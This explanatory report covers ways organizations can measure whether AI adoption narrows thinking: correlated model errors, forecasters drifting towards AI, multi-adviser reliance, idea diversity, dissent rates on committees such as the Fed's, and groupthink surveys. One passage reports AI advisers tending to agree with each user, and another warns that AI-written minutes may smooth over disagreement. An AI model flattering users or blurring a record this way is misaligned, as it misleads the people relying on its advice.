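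An organization without an answer key could compare the models' writing. Compression software shrinks two texts further when they share patterns. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used this to measure how similarly 38 models answered 100 open-ended prompts, after adjusting for the length of the answers and the characters in them. Pairs of models whose answers differed more also shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Five-model panels chosen for dissimilar answers gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable panels, a modest gain.

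Asking one model repeatedly is much less useful. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million rough estimates of hard-to-measure quantities from 15 small models. Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty answers each from a different model would have been worth 1.65. When copies of a model debated one another for three rounds, the spread of their answers fell by 93 percent, which a noise audit would have recorded as a great improvement, but the error they shared did not change.

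Asking the same model to argue as an optimist and then as a sceptic may not add much independence. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) compared an open model before and after its developer trained it to follow certain values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when circumstances justified a change. Leading commercial models were at least as rigid. Two departments that describe a dilemma differently to the same product may therefore get the same advice.

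### Have the models' errors reached the staff?

Shared errors in AI systems do little harm to an organization whose staff ignore those systems. Spiro looked for signs that human forecasters had moved towards the models' predictions after ChatGPT appeared on November 30, 2022. For each of 179 Metaculus questions open at that time, Spiro compared the community's last forecast before November 1, 2022, with its first after February 1, 2023. The forecasts shifted towards the models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20, which was unlikely to be due to chance.

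But forecasters also move towards the truth as news arrives, and the models' predictions were often close to the truth. Spiro separated the two effects with a regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result:

change in forecast = a + b × (outcome − earlier forecast) + c × (AI forecast − earlier forecast)

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The number b measures movement towards the truth, and c measures any further movement towards the AI. Spiro estimated a as −0.015, b as 0.061 and c as 0.023. If the community gave an event a 40 percent chance, the AI gave it 70 percent, and the event later happened, the formula predicts that the community's forecast would rise by about 3 percentage points, with only 0.7 of that coming from the pull towards the AI.

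The estimate of c was not statistically significant, but this is only weak evidence that the models had no influence. If the true value were 0.023, a study of this size would have detected it only 23 percent of the time. The margin of error runs from −0.027 to 0.073, and at the upper end the AI would have added about 2 points to the forecast in the example. Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions.

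The timing is a greater weakness. The later forecasts date from early 2023, when few people had used ChatGPT for long. The AI predictions came from models that did not exist then, so no forecaster could have copied them. The regression could detect an influence only if the ChatGPT of early 2023 made predictions similar to those of the later models. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and their community forecast was much more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to AI.

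An organization could run a better version on its own records because it knows when its staff got access to the AI and can save what the AI answered at the time. It needs the staff's forecast on each question before and after they got access, the AI's forecast, and the outcome. The questions the AI got wrong are the most informative, because when it was right, copying the AI and following the news move a forecast in the same direction. If some departments get the AI later than others, the organization can also estimate c for people without access. Any pull among them must come from something other than the AI, such as a news report that influenced both people and the model.

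Spiro's data give another reason to collect a baseline. Before ChatGPT, human forecasters were already too optimistic or pessimistic about much the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Five areas are too few to prove much, but the models plausibly learned these errors from what people had written. If a manager finds that staff and AI now make the same mistakes, the staff may have been making them before they used AI.

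Convergence can also be an improvement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI advice made people's choices more alike, even though the AI tended to agree with each user, a tendency that on its own pushes people apart. The advice probably contained useful information that brought people with different starting beliefs closer to the right decision.

Suppose twenty analysts adopt an AI system and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Their effective number of independent opinions falls from 4.2 to 1.9. If the variance of each analyst's error also falls by 60 percent, their average forecast improves slightly, with its error variance falling from 24 to 21 percent of a single analyst's original variance. If each analyst's variance had fallen by only 30 percent, the average forecast would have become worse, although every analyst had improved.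 The effective number therefore has to be read together with individual accuracy.

### Advice from several AIs at once

Careful employees may ask three chatbots the same question and feel safer if the answers match. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people use advice from several AIs. In the study, 348 people made predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, then saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, each right 70 percent of the time, before making a final choice. Three advisers improved people's accuracy more than one did, but five were no better than three. People relied on the advisers too much when they all agreed. A single dissenting adviser reduced the pressure to agree, while wide disagreement confused people.

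The advisers were simple statistical models, with explanations written by GPT-4o, and the participants were online workers who had no colleagues to consult and no career at stake. The experiment therefore shows that agreement among AIs is persuasive, but not how often it misleads an organization's staff. An organization could measure this by recording when employees consulted several systems, whether the answers matched, and how many of the matching answers were wrong.

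Too much agreement can be a sign that advisers are not independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers should disagree. If twenty advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, at least two of them will dissent on about 61 percent of questions, even though the majority is almost always right. Three independent loan officers who are each right 80 percent of the time would be expected to split on 48 percent of applications, as the bank's officers did before they had the AI. A real panel may split less often because many questions are easy or because some advisers are better than others. For example, three officers who always judge 600 of 1,000 applications correctly and guess on the other 400 would split on only 30 percent of the 1,000, without influencing one another. Sasahara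 and colleagues use "dissent deficit" only for a shortfall that remains after allowing for such reasons, and they treat that shortfall as evidence that the advisers are not independent. An organization should therefore estimate accuracy separately for easy and hard cases before it treats a shortage of splits as a sign of copying.

Disagreement is most useful when it triggers a second look. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person and an AI judge each case separately and, if they disagree, a second person decides. On data about skin cancer, fake videos, world events and criminal rearrests, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments.

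The method lets an organization put a value on independence. At the same bank, officers are right on 80 percent of applications and the AI is right on 92 percent. Suppose their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 applications, the first officer and the AI disagree on 248, and after the second officer decides these, 934 decisions are right. The AI alone, or officers who always adopted its answer, would get 920 right. Independence adds 14 correct decisions per thousand, or fewer if the officers and the AI tend to fail on the same files. The process takes 1,248 human judgments, and whether the gain justifies that work depends on what a bad loan costs.

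### When there is no right answer

A company that wants ideas for new products can't measure error correlation, because there are no correct answers to check the ideas against. It can instead measure how much the ideas overlap. The company will use only the best few, so a hundred similar ideas are worth much less to it than a hundred different ones.

Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School reanalysed experiments in which people came up with ideas, including one that asked for a toy using a brick and a fan. In the toy task, 94 percent of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with other ideas, according to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that nine participants separately chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". People who worked without AI produced only unique ideas, according to Penn Today. The toy task gave the most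 extreme result, and the experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old.

The follow-up, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), compared students' ideas for products costing under $50 with GPT-4's. GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely to be in the top tenth, judged by whether customers would buy the product, but they were more alike. Newer models' ideas were more varied than older models' but less varied than people's. Combining ideas from several suppliers' models increased the variety, and so did giving a model different roles to play, which brought it almost to the human level. A company can therefore lose variety through the way it uses AI, and recover much of it without giving up AI.

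In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more varied after an AI asked them questions, but less varied in one of two tasks when an AI made suggestions. An experiment by Gilbert and colleagues (2024) showed more than 800 people ideas from earlier participants, with varying numbers of ChatGPT ideas mixed in. People who saw many AI ideas collectively produced more varied ideas than those who saw none, although their individual ideas were no more creative.

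All these participants worked on short tasks for a researcher and had no shared training, customers or managers. Employees who have worked together for years may already think alike, which would leave less variety for AI to remove. The best field evidence comes from science, not companies. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that scientists who adopted AI tools published 67 percent more papers than others and received about three times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5 percent narrower, and papers citing the same work referred to one another 24 percent less often. The scientists chose whether to use AI, so these differences may partly reflect who adopted it and in which subjects.

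A company can make a similar comparison with its own proposals. It would pick a hundred at random from before it had AI and a hundred from after, remove the dates, and have several people sort them into groups that share a central idea. Fewer groups in the later set would mean less variety, as long as the company asked for the same kind of proposal in both periods.

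## Counting dissent

Sorting old proposals into groups shows only whether a company's ideas have become more alike. The minutes of its meetings may show whether anybody spoke against the ones it adopted. The dissent rate is the share of decisions in which at least one member's disagreement is on record. It is easy to compute because most boards and committees already keep minutes, and unlike error correlation, it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer.

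### What goes into the count

An organization's dissent rate depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose a board approves forty routine payments in a single vote and then votes on a merger, which one director opposes. Its dissent rate is 50 percent. If the secretary lists each payment as a separate decision, the rate falls to about 2 percent, although nobody has behaved differently. Leaving out routine items, or counting only decisions above a certain value, makes the rate more meaningful.

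A count of dissent also depends on what qualifies as an objection. The best long record of votes comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its April 2026 meeting had the most dissents in decades, according to Axios' *Fed holds rates steady amid the most dissents in decades* (2026). But only one of the four dissenters wanted a different interest rate, according to Gioino's *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (2026). The other three objected to wording that signalled future cuts, so a researcher could reasonably count one dissent or four.

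Finally, people must have a chance to object. The presidents of the Fed's twelve regional banks all join the discussion, but only some vote in any year. In December 2025 the committee cut its rate, and two members voted for no cut. Advisor Perspectives' *The Fed's Silent Dissenters* (2025) points out that six officials submitted projections that implied no cut. Some of the six had no vote, and Bloomberg's *‘Silent Dissents’ Reveal Growing Fed Resistance to Powell’s Cuts* (2025) reports that more non-voting presidents than voters signalled opposition. Companies have the same problem if the engineers who doubt a product don't attend the meeting that approves it.

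### How much agreement to expect

A dissent rate means little without a baseline. If each of n members independently objects with probability p, the share of votes with at least one objection is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that each member objects | 5 members | 9 members | 12 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% unanimous | 39% unanimous | 28% unanimous |
| 5% | 77% | 63% | 54% |
| 2% | 90% | 83% | 78% |

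A committee of nine whose members each disagree one time in ten should therefore split on 61 percent of its votes. The table also shows that a large committee will have a higher dissent rate than a small one even if its members are no more outspoken, so comparing the two rates directly is unfair.

As with the bank's loan officers, easy decisions make unanimity more common than the formula predicts. Suppose half of the committee's decisions are so easy that nobody objects, and on the other half each of the nine members objects one time in five. Each member still objects one time in ten overall, but 57 percent of the votes are unanimous. A rate well above 57 percent would suggest that the members share the same information, bargain before the vote, or keep quiet.

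A committee can find out why its open vote was unanimous by holding two secret ballots, one before the discussion and one after the open vote. If the members agree on the first ballot, they probably relied on the same information or settled the matter beforehand. If they disagree on the first ballot but agree on the second, the discussion changed their minds. If they still disagree on the second ballot, some of them voted against their own view in the open vote.

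### Ninety years of votes at the Fed

The St. Louis Fed's *A Timeline of "No" Votes* lists 480 dissents from 1936 to 2016. It does not classify 59 of them as calls for higher or lower rates, either because the records give no reason or because the member objected to wording. The number of dissents per meeting varied greatly between chairs.

| Chair | Period | Dissents per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas McCabe | 1948–1951 | 0 |
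| William McChesney Martin | 1951–1970 | 0.51 |
| Arthur Burns | 1970–1978 | 0.62 |
| G. William Miller | 1978–1979 | 1.42 |
| Paul Volcker | 1979–1987 | 1.23 |
| Alan Greenspan | 1987–2006 | 0.54 |
| Ben Bernanke | 2006–2014 | 0.73 |
| Janet Yellen | 2014–2016 | 0.78 |
| Kevin Warsh | June–October 2026 | 1.25 |

The table leaves out Jerome Powell, whose term began after the St. Louis Fed's count ends. His first ten meetings produced no dissents, according to Reuters' *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (2026), and his last, in April 2026, produced four.

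The last row covers only four meetings. Warsh's first meeting had no dissents, and his second, in July, had three from members who wanted to raise rates. The committee then raised rates unanimously in September (Mueller, 2026, *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates*). In October it voted 10–2 to leave them unchanged, with Governor Lisa Cook and Cleveland Fed president Beth Hammack calling for another increase. Gioino found that a governor and a regional president had not dissented on the same side since 1992. One more meeting without dissents would lower Warsh's average to 1.0, so it is too early to call his committee unusually divided.

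McCabe's 19 unanimous meetings in a row may reflect how little the members had to decide. For most of that period the Fed was helping the Treasury borrow cheaply, and only an agreement in 1951 freed it to direct policy towards goals such as low inflation. Without this context, the record looks like extreme conformity, because even if each of twelve members had dissented only one time in a hundred, a run that long would have happened by chance only about one time in ten.

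Of the dissents the St. Louis Fed could classify, 190 of the 227 by regional presidents called for tighter policy, and 125 of the 194 by governors called for easier policy. Local boards choose the regional presidents, while the president of the United States appoints the governors. If this explains the difference, the dissents come partly from how the committee's members are chosen, and a company that fills its board from a single department should expect fewer dissents.

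### Disagreement that never reaches the vote

A vote can miss a lot of disagreement, as the Fed's transcripts show. For *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (2023), Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues read the transcripts of 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990 and recorded the interest rate each participant wanted. Members cast 8 percent of their votes against the decision. But a member whose preferred rate was a percentage point away from the decision, a very large gap, was only about 6 percentage points more likely to dissent than one who agreed with it.

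Who chaired the committee mattered more. After allowing for the size of the disagreement, Howes and colleagues found that members were about 5 percentage points more likely to dissent under Volcker and Greenspan than under Martin, and almost 12 points more likely under Miller. A change in the dissent rate after a new chief executive arrives may therefore reflect how the new chief treats objections rather than how often people disagree.

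Each dissent in the previous four meetings also seems to have reduced the influence of a member's preferences on the committee's decisions by almost 20 percent. Howes and colleagues interpret this as a punishment, but they acknowledge that members may dissent only once they realise that the committee is moving away from them, in which case they would have lost influence anyway. Members may also have good reasons to vote with the majority, such as thinking that a divided vote would weaken the institution, or that they can win the argument later if they give way now. Meyer (1998), then a Fed governor, called it quite common for members to hold different opinions and still vote unanimously, for example when they disagreed about timing but not principle.

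The Fed's governors also vote without the regional presidents on matters such as regulations and bank mergers, hundreds of times a year according to the Star Tribune. Their dissents averaged 21 a year from 1986 to 1993 and five a year from 1994 to 1997, then stopped for ten years. At a cautious estimate of five governors voting on 200 matters a year, that makes 10,000 individual votes without an objection. If each governor had objected once in a thousand votes on average, the chance of such a record would have been about 1 in 22,000. The governors and their staff presumably settled most differences before the vote, and many of the matters were routine, but the record alone can't show whether they settled those differences well.

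Kwok Ping Tsang and Zichao Yang built an index of hidden dissent from the words in the Fed's meeting records. *Powell Hands Warsh a Dissent Surge, But Not Really a Divided Fed* reports that the index reached 0.28 in November 2022, when the vote was unanimous, but only 0.23 at the April 2026 meeting, which had four dissents. An organization could have a language model rate the disagreement in its minutes in a similar way. But if a language model also wrote the minutes, it may have smoothed over a disagreement that a human secretary would have noted, and the rating would then depend on the note-taking software.

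### What publishing the discussion does

In 1993 the Fed decided to publish full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings with a five-year delay. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used the change to test whether people object less when outsiders will eventually read their words. They reasoned that members who care about their careers have more to lose from a mistaken objection if it is public. They found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair after the change.

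Comparing the same committee before and after a change is better than comparing two committees, but other things changed too. Inflation was lower and steadier after 1993, so members may have had less to argue about. Objections may also have moved to conversations before the meeting, where no one recorded them.

Publication also had benefits. Hansen, McMahon and Prat, in *Greater transparency at the Fed has led to better informed, though sterile*, analysed the language of the transcripts and concluded that the debate became better informed but more sterile. Companies may now face the same trade-off, because AI assistants can transcribe every meeting. An employee who knows that the chief executive can search the transcript may prepare more carefully and object less. A company that introduces such a tool should expect its dissent rate to change for this reason alone, and should avoid introducing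 it in the same month as an AI system whose effect on dissent it wants to measure.

### Britain's rate-setters and China's directors

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members, like the committee in the baseline table. It publishes each member's vote, and members are expected to vote for the rate they think best. The other members sometimes outvote even the governor, as they did Mervyn King in 2005. These customs make dissent ordinary, so a higher dissent rate than the Fed's would not show that British officials think more independently.

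Counting dissents can be awkward even here. In August 2025, four members wanted to keep the rate unchanged, four wanted to cut it by a quarter of a point, and Alan Taylor wanted to cut it by half a point. No option had a majority, so the committee voted again and Taylor supported the smaller cut, which passed 5–4. The final vote had four dissenters, but five members had first preferred a different outcome.

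Petra Gerlach-Kristen, in *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?* (2004), found that when the average member of the British committee had voted for a higher rate than the committee adopted, the rate tended to rise later. Dissenters were therefore often early and not simply contrary. This is some evidence that dissent is a valid measure of epistemic health, though it shows that the committee later agreed with the dissenters, not that they were right about the economy.

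Company boards rarely publish their votes, but Chinese regulators have required listed companies to disclose the opinions of their independent directors, who are meant to have no other ties to the company. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao, 2016) used the disclosures from 2004 to 2012 to compare directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences between companies or proposals could not explain the results. Directors with more at stake in their careers dissented more, and dissenters later gained more board seats and faced a lower risk of regulatory sanctions.

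In *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2016), Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna found that Chinese directors who dissented were more likely to stop serving as directors altogether. They also found that directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who had appointed them left. The two studies reach different conclusions about whether dissent benefits directors, but if Ma and Khanna are right about appointments, a board can learn something by comparing the dissent rate of directors the current chair chose with that of directors someone else chose.

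### When more objections are a good sign

A rising count of reported problems may mean that an organization has become more honest. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units, expecting units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer. Instead, the units that nurses rated more highly had more errors on record. An observer who didn't know the error rates then visited the units and found large differences in how openly nurses discussed mistakes. In some units they treated errors as something to learn from, and in others they feared blame. Edmondson concluded that the better units probably reported more of their errors rather than making more.

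The study covered only eight units and could not establish how many errors actually occurred. But the problem it uncovered affects every count that relies on people speaking up. Suppose one unit makes 40 errors and reports 10, while another makes 20 and reports 15. The second unit is safer and more open, but a manager who sees only the reports will think it is worse. To avoid this mistake, the hospital needs an independent estimate of total errors, for example from an auditor who checks a random sample of patient charts.

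A dissent rate should rise when a new chair starts to invite objections, and a manager who treats the rise as a sign of conflict may end the improvement. The rate may also rise because colleagues have stopped trusting one another. Reading the objections would help tell these cases apart, because an objection that cites a missing cost estimate is easy to distinguish from one that repeats an old quarrel.

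### Real and appointed dissenters

Some organizations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against a proposal, whatever that person believes. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers tested the practice in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Some groups included a member who sincerely held a minority view, while others included one who had been told to argue for it. The researchers varied whether the group knew what the appointed advocate really believed. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any kind of devil's advocate, even one who believed the position they were told to argue.

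One explanation is that people work harder to answer an opponent who might not give in. They can dismiss an appointed critic as someone playing a part, and may even become more confident because they feel they have considered the other side. But the experiment compared the two kinds of dissenter in groups assembled for research. In a company where nobody dares to object, the realistic alternative to a devil's advocate may be no objection.

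An organization should count appointed objections separately from those that staff raise on their own. If it requires a devil's advocate at every meeting, its dissent rate will be 100 percent whether or not anyone else would have objected. If it sets a target for dissent, people may stage objections to meet it.

### AI as the objector

A language model can play devil's advocate at almost no cost and without the career risk a person might face. Chun-Wei Chiang, Zhuoran Lu and colleagues tried this in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024). Groups made decisions with a recommendation from one AI system, while a language model argued against either that recommendation or the majority view in the group. The researchers found some evidence that groups relied on the recommendation more appropriately when the language model argued against it. Groups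 generally did not find the task much more laborious with the devil's advocate.

Debate between two AIs can also help people who start out wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. The participants chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, each defended one statement. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single copy argued for one answer and participants could question it, the share went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which was not a significant change.

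A committee that receives one AI recommendation resembles the participants who heard only one side. However, a good model usually recommends the option it has found to be best, whereas Carro and colleagues assigned the lone advocate a true or false answer in advance. The participants also had no colleagues to contradict and no previous decision to defend. The result therefore supports asking for the case against a proposal as well as the case for it, but it doesn't show that a model can replace a colleague who sincerely disagrees. The participants may simply have learned new facts, whereas a board reluctant to contradict its chair often knows the facts already.

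### Objections to AI-backed proposals

The overall dissent rate matters less for epistemic health than whether staff object less once an AI has recommended an option. They could well object less, since the AI may supply a fluent answer to every obvious doubt, and an employee who disagrees may have to explain why they know better than a system the company paid for. Tsuchiya and Baba found that people relied too much on AI advisers when the advisers all agreed, though their participants were deciding alone. *AI Is Undermining Leaders’ Judgment. Here’s What to Do About It* recommends that organizations protect their judgment through "intentional dissent".

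Comparing the number of objections to AI-backed proposals with the number for similar proposals made without AI is more informative than the overall rate of objections. No published study appears to have made this comparison in a working organization. Studies of how often individuals override AI advice are much more common, but rejecting a suggestion on a screen doesn't require an employee to contradict a colleague in person.

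To make the comparison, the organization has to record whether an AI recommended each proposal, and compare proposals of the same kind and value. It also has to know how the proposals turned out, because people should object less if the AI's proposals are better. Suppose a company carries out 200 proposals that an AI recommended and 200 that no AI recommended, including those that drew objections.

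| | Without AI | AI-backed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 200 | 200 |
| Turned out badly | 40 | 20 |
| Drew an objection | 40 | 20 |
| Turned out badly and drew an objection | 16 | 4 |
| Share of bad proposals that drew an objection | 40% | 20% |

Staff objected to 40 percent of the bad proposals without AI but only 20 percent with it, so they have become less likely to spot a bad proposal or less willing to say so. This is hard to see from the overall dissent rate, which fell from 20 to 10 percent, because the share of bad proposals also halved. The company is still better off overall, since the number of bad proposals that nobody opposed fell from 24 to 16.

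Managers may also choose to consult the AI on unusually easy or difficult proposals, which would distort the comparison. The company can avoid this by obtaining an AI recommendation for every proposal and choosing at random which ones the committee sees before it votes. The committee could still read the rest after voting, and vote again if it wished.

The calculation needs many proposals. With the usual 80 percent chance of detection and 5 percent risk of a false alarm, detecting a fall in the dissent rate from 20 to 10 percent takes about 200 proposals with AI and 200 without it. Detecting that the share of bad proposals that drew an objection fell from 40 to 20 percent takes about 78 bad proposals in each group. At the rates in the table, that means about 390 proposals without AI and 780 with it. A lender or an insurer with many committees could collect that many in a year, but a company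 board that makes thirty important decisions a year could not.

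## Groupthink scales and staff surveys

A board that makes only thirty important decisions a year can learn little from its dissent rate, but it can ask its members why nobody objected. Researchers have written questionnaires for this purpose since the early 1980s, most of which build on the work of the American psychologist Irving Janis. In 1971 he used the term groupthink for what happens when a group's drive for agreement overrides its appraisal of the alternatives.

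### Janis's model

Janis developed the theory of groupthink from decisions in American foreign policy. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a review of the research, lists the original cases. Four were failures: the neglect of Pearl Harbor's defences in 1941, the advance into North Korea, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War. Janis contrasted them with the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis, and later added the Watergate cover-up to the failures.

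*Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) describes Janis's groupthink model as a chain of causes. It starts with a cohesive group, which Janis considered necessary but not sufficient. The risk grows if the group has little contact with outsiders, its leader pushes a favourite option, it has no methodical procedure, or its members share a background and ideology. Stress also raises the risk, for example when the group faces a threat and sees little hope of a better solution than the leader's. These conditions produce a drive for agreement, which Janis recognised by eight symptoms. The examples in the table are invented.

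| Symptom | How it might look on a bank's lending committee |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Members assume that their loans don't go bad |
| Belief in the group's morality | Nobody asks whether the terms are fair |
| Collective rationalization | Members explain away a warning from the auditors |
| Stereotypes of outsiders | Members assume that critics don't understand banking |
| Self-censorship | A member keeps a doubt private |
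| Illusion of unanimity | Members take silence for agreement |
| Pressure on dissenters | Colleagues treat an objection as disloyal |
| "Mindguards" | One member keeps bad news from the others |

A group with these symptoms makes decisions badly in seven ways. It considers too few alternatives and too few objectives, does not re-examine its preferred option or the ones it rejected, searches poorly for information, favours information that supports its choice, and makes no contingency plans. Janis thought such decisions were more likely to fail, but not certain to.

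Janis also set a strict test, which Aldag (2022) quotes in *Groupthink*. An investigator must find practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions and the defects in the decision process. A survey that detects only two or three symptoms therefore hasn't detected groupthink as Janis defined it.

### Questionnaires and their reliability

An observer can't see most of the eight symptoms of groupthink, because they are private beliefs or things people refrain from saying. Esser found only two studies that used a questionnaire to measure all eight. One used 24 questions by Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari, and the other used the Groupthink Index, a commercial management training product with five questions on each symptom.

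Researchers usually check questionnaires like the Groupthink Index with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently answers to questions on the same subject rise and fall together. It is close to 1 if they do and close to 0 if they don't, and many researchers want at least 0.70. Among 284 people, the full index scored 0.70, but its scales for individual symptoms of groupthink scored between 0.02 and 0.46.

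The alpha for the whole index is less impressive than it looks, because alpha rises with the number of questions. With 40 questions, an average correlation of only about 0.06 between questions produces an alpha of 0.70. Moorhead and Montanari's questionnaire did somewhat better, with alphas of 0.55 to 0.77, but the answers fell into four clusters instead of eight.

Esser suspects that the wording is part of the problem. The questions are often about the rest of the group, and members can't know how often a colleague kept quiet. He would ask people about their own behaviour and add up the answers. To measure the illusion of unanimity, he would ask each member whether they had believed that everybody agreed. A board that also held a secret ballot could check this belief. If all eight directors say that everyone else supported a merger, but the ballot shows that three opposed it, the unanimity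 was an illusion.

### Thirty teams in a crisis

Most tests of groupthink theory have used historical cases or students. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large corporations. Each team agreed on a crisis it had faced in the past year. Its members then separately answered questions about six of the eight symptoms, the quality of the decision process and how well the team had resolved the crisis.

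The six symptom questions had an alpha of only 0.25, because they measured two different things. In the first, which Choi and Kim called "concurrence seeking", members criticised people who raised questions, rationalized contrary information and withheld objections to preserve unity. In the second, "group identity", members believed their solution was ethically right, agreed on it completely and were confident of producing good solutions.

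| Correlation with | Defective decision-making | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrence seeking | 0.44 | −0.19 |
| Group identity | −0.41 | 0.47 |

Concurrence seeking was associated with poor decision-making, as Janis would have predicted, but its link to performance was too weak to distinguish from chance. Teams with a strong group identity reported better decision-making and better results. A company that added all six answers into one score would have rated some of its most successful teams worse.

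Members who are proud of their team may give it good marks for everything. To reduce this problem, Choi and Kim divided each team in two and compared one half's account of the group with the other half's account of its results. The correlation between group identity and performance fell from 0.65 to 0.47. But both halves knew how the crisis had ended, and Choi and Kim acknowledge that success may have led people to remember more unity and confidence than they had felt.

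The wording of the questions may also explain the result. A member who reports that everyone agreed may be describing real agreement, and a confident team may have good reason to be confident. Janis counted these beliefs as symptoms only when they were illusions, and the questions didn't establish whether they were. With only 30 teams, the margins of error are also wide, running from 0.13 to 0.71 for the link between group identity and performance and from −0.51 to 0.18 for concurrence seeking. The study therefore doesn't show that pressure to agree is harmless.

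### Sorting the historical record

Researchers can also apply the model to decisions whose participants are dead or unwilling to answer questions. In a Q-sort, a rater reads about a group and sorts a fixed set of statements by how well each describes it. *The Group Dynamics Q-Sort in Organizational Research* (Peterson, Owens and Martorana, 1999) describes a set of 100 statements for this purpose. The researcher correlates the rater's sort with the one that an ideal case of groupthink would produce.

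Tetlock and colleagues (1992) did this for ten political decisions, sorting the statements to match the views in books and articles about each case. Esser considers it the most rigorous study of historical cases. The study confirmed Janis's classification of his seven cases and also identified the appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink.

Authors who know a decision failed may describe the discussion as worse than it was, so the sorting could have reproduced outcome bias. But the American missions to rescue the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and the hostages in Iran in 1980 showed more signs of careful deliberation than of groupthink, although Tetlock and colleagues judged both outcomes disappointing. The method can therefore give a failed decision a good score. The study also found that cohesion and stress, two of Janis's conditions for groupthink, contributed little.

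*Group Dynamics in Top Management Teams* (Peterson, Owens and colleagues, 1998) applied the Q-sort to the leadership teams of seven Fortune 500 companies, once when each team was succeeding and once when it was failing. The failing teams resembled the groupthink pattern and the successful ones resembled Janis's pattern of vigilance, but patterns from other theories fitted the teams better. Successful teams were often cohesive, with strong, opinionated leaders, and some failing teams argued until they split into factions.

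Texts can also supply evidence of groupthink. In 1979 Tetlock coded the public statements of leaders in Janis's cases for integrative complexity, the degree to which a speaker weighs several points of view and connects them. Leaders in the groupthink cases spoke more simplistically about policy and more favourably about their own side than leaders in the other cases, but they were no more hostile to their opponents. A company could code its minutes the same way. Public speeches are weaker evidence than minutes, since a politician who has heard every objection in private may still give a simple speech.

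James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded 88 statements in the official report on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Twice as many were evidence for groupthink as against it, and the ratio rose in the last day before launch. Aldag and Fuller object that the study had no comparison group and that any group nearing a deadline converges on a decision. To answer this, a researcher would have to code the minutes of meetings that led to good and bad decisions in the same organization, without knowing which were which.

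### The experiments and the dispute over them

The experiments support Janis most consistently on leadership. In one by Richardson (1994), which Esser describes, some groups had a leader trained to promote a particular solution. These groups reported more symptoms of groupthink, mentioned fewer facts and decided faster than groups with a neutral leader. Groups of people who tended to conform did not show more symptoms. A company worried about groupthink may therefore learn more by asking whether the chair speaks first than by testing the personalities of its directors.

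Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found little or no support for a link between groupthink and cohesion, which Janis thought was a necessary condition. In some of the studies, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less, perhaps because people find it easier to contradict friends. According to Aldag, a larger test by Won-Woo Park in 2000 supported only two of the 23 predictions of Janis's model, and seven significant results were the opposite of what it predicted.

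Aldag and Fuller argue that researchers have been too generous to groupthink theory. For example, Courtright found one significant result in a 1978 experiment but still concluded that the theory was "essentially correct". Aldag and Fuller also point out that groups meet for reasons other than making the best decision, such as winning the commitment of the people who have to carry it out. Aldag adds that some writers use "groupthink" for whatever came before a bad outcome, which makes the claim that groupthink causes bad outcomes true by definition.

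Esser replies that groupthink is a syndrome, which an investigator can recognise from the overall pattern even if some symptoms are missing, as when a group has no opponents to stereotype. He adds that few laboratory studies made their participants feel like a real group, which may be why the tests of cohesion failed. Janis co-wrote a study of 19 international crises in which decisions made with more of the seven defects had worse outcomes.

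The syndrome argument is reasonable for a historian but awkward for measurement, because nobody has established how many symptoms amount to groupthink. A company can use a groupthink scale to track members' reports of pressure, self-censorship and domineering leaders, each from year to year, but the score cannot establish that a team "has groupthink" or predict that its next decision will fail.

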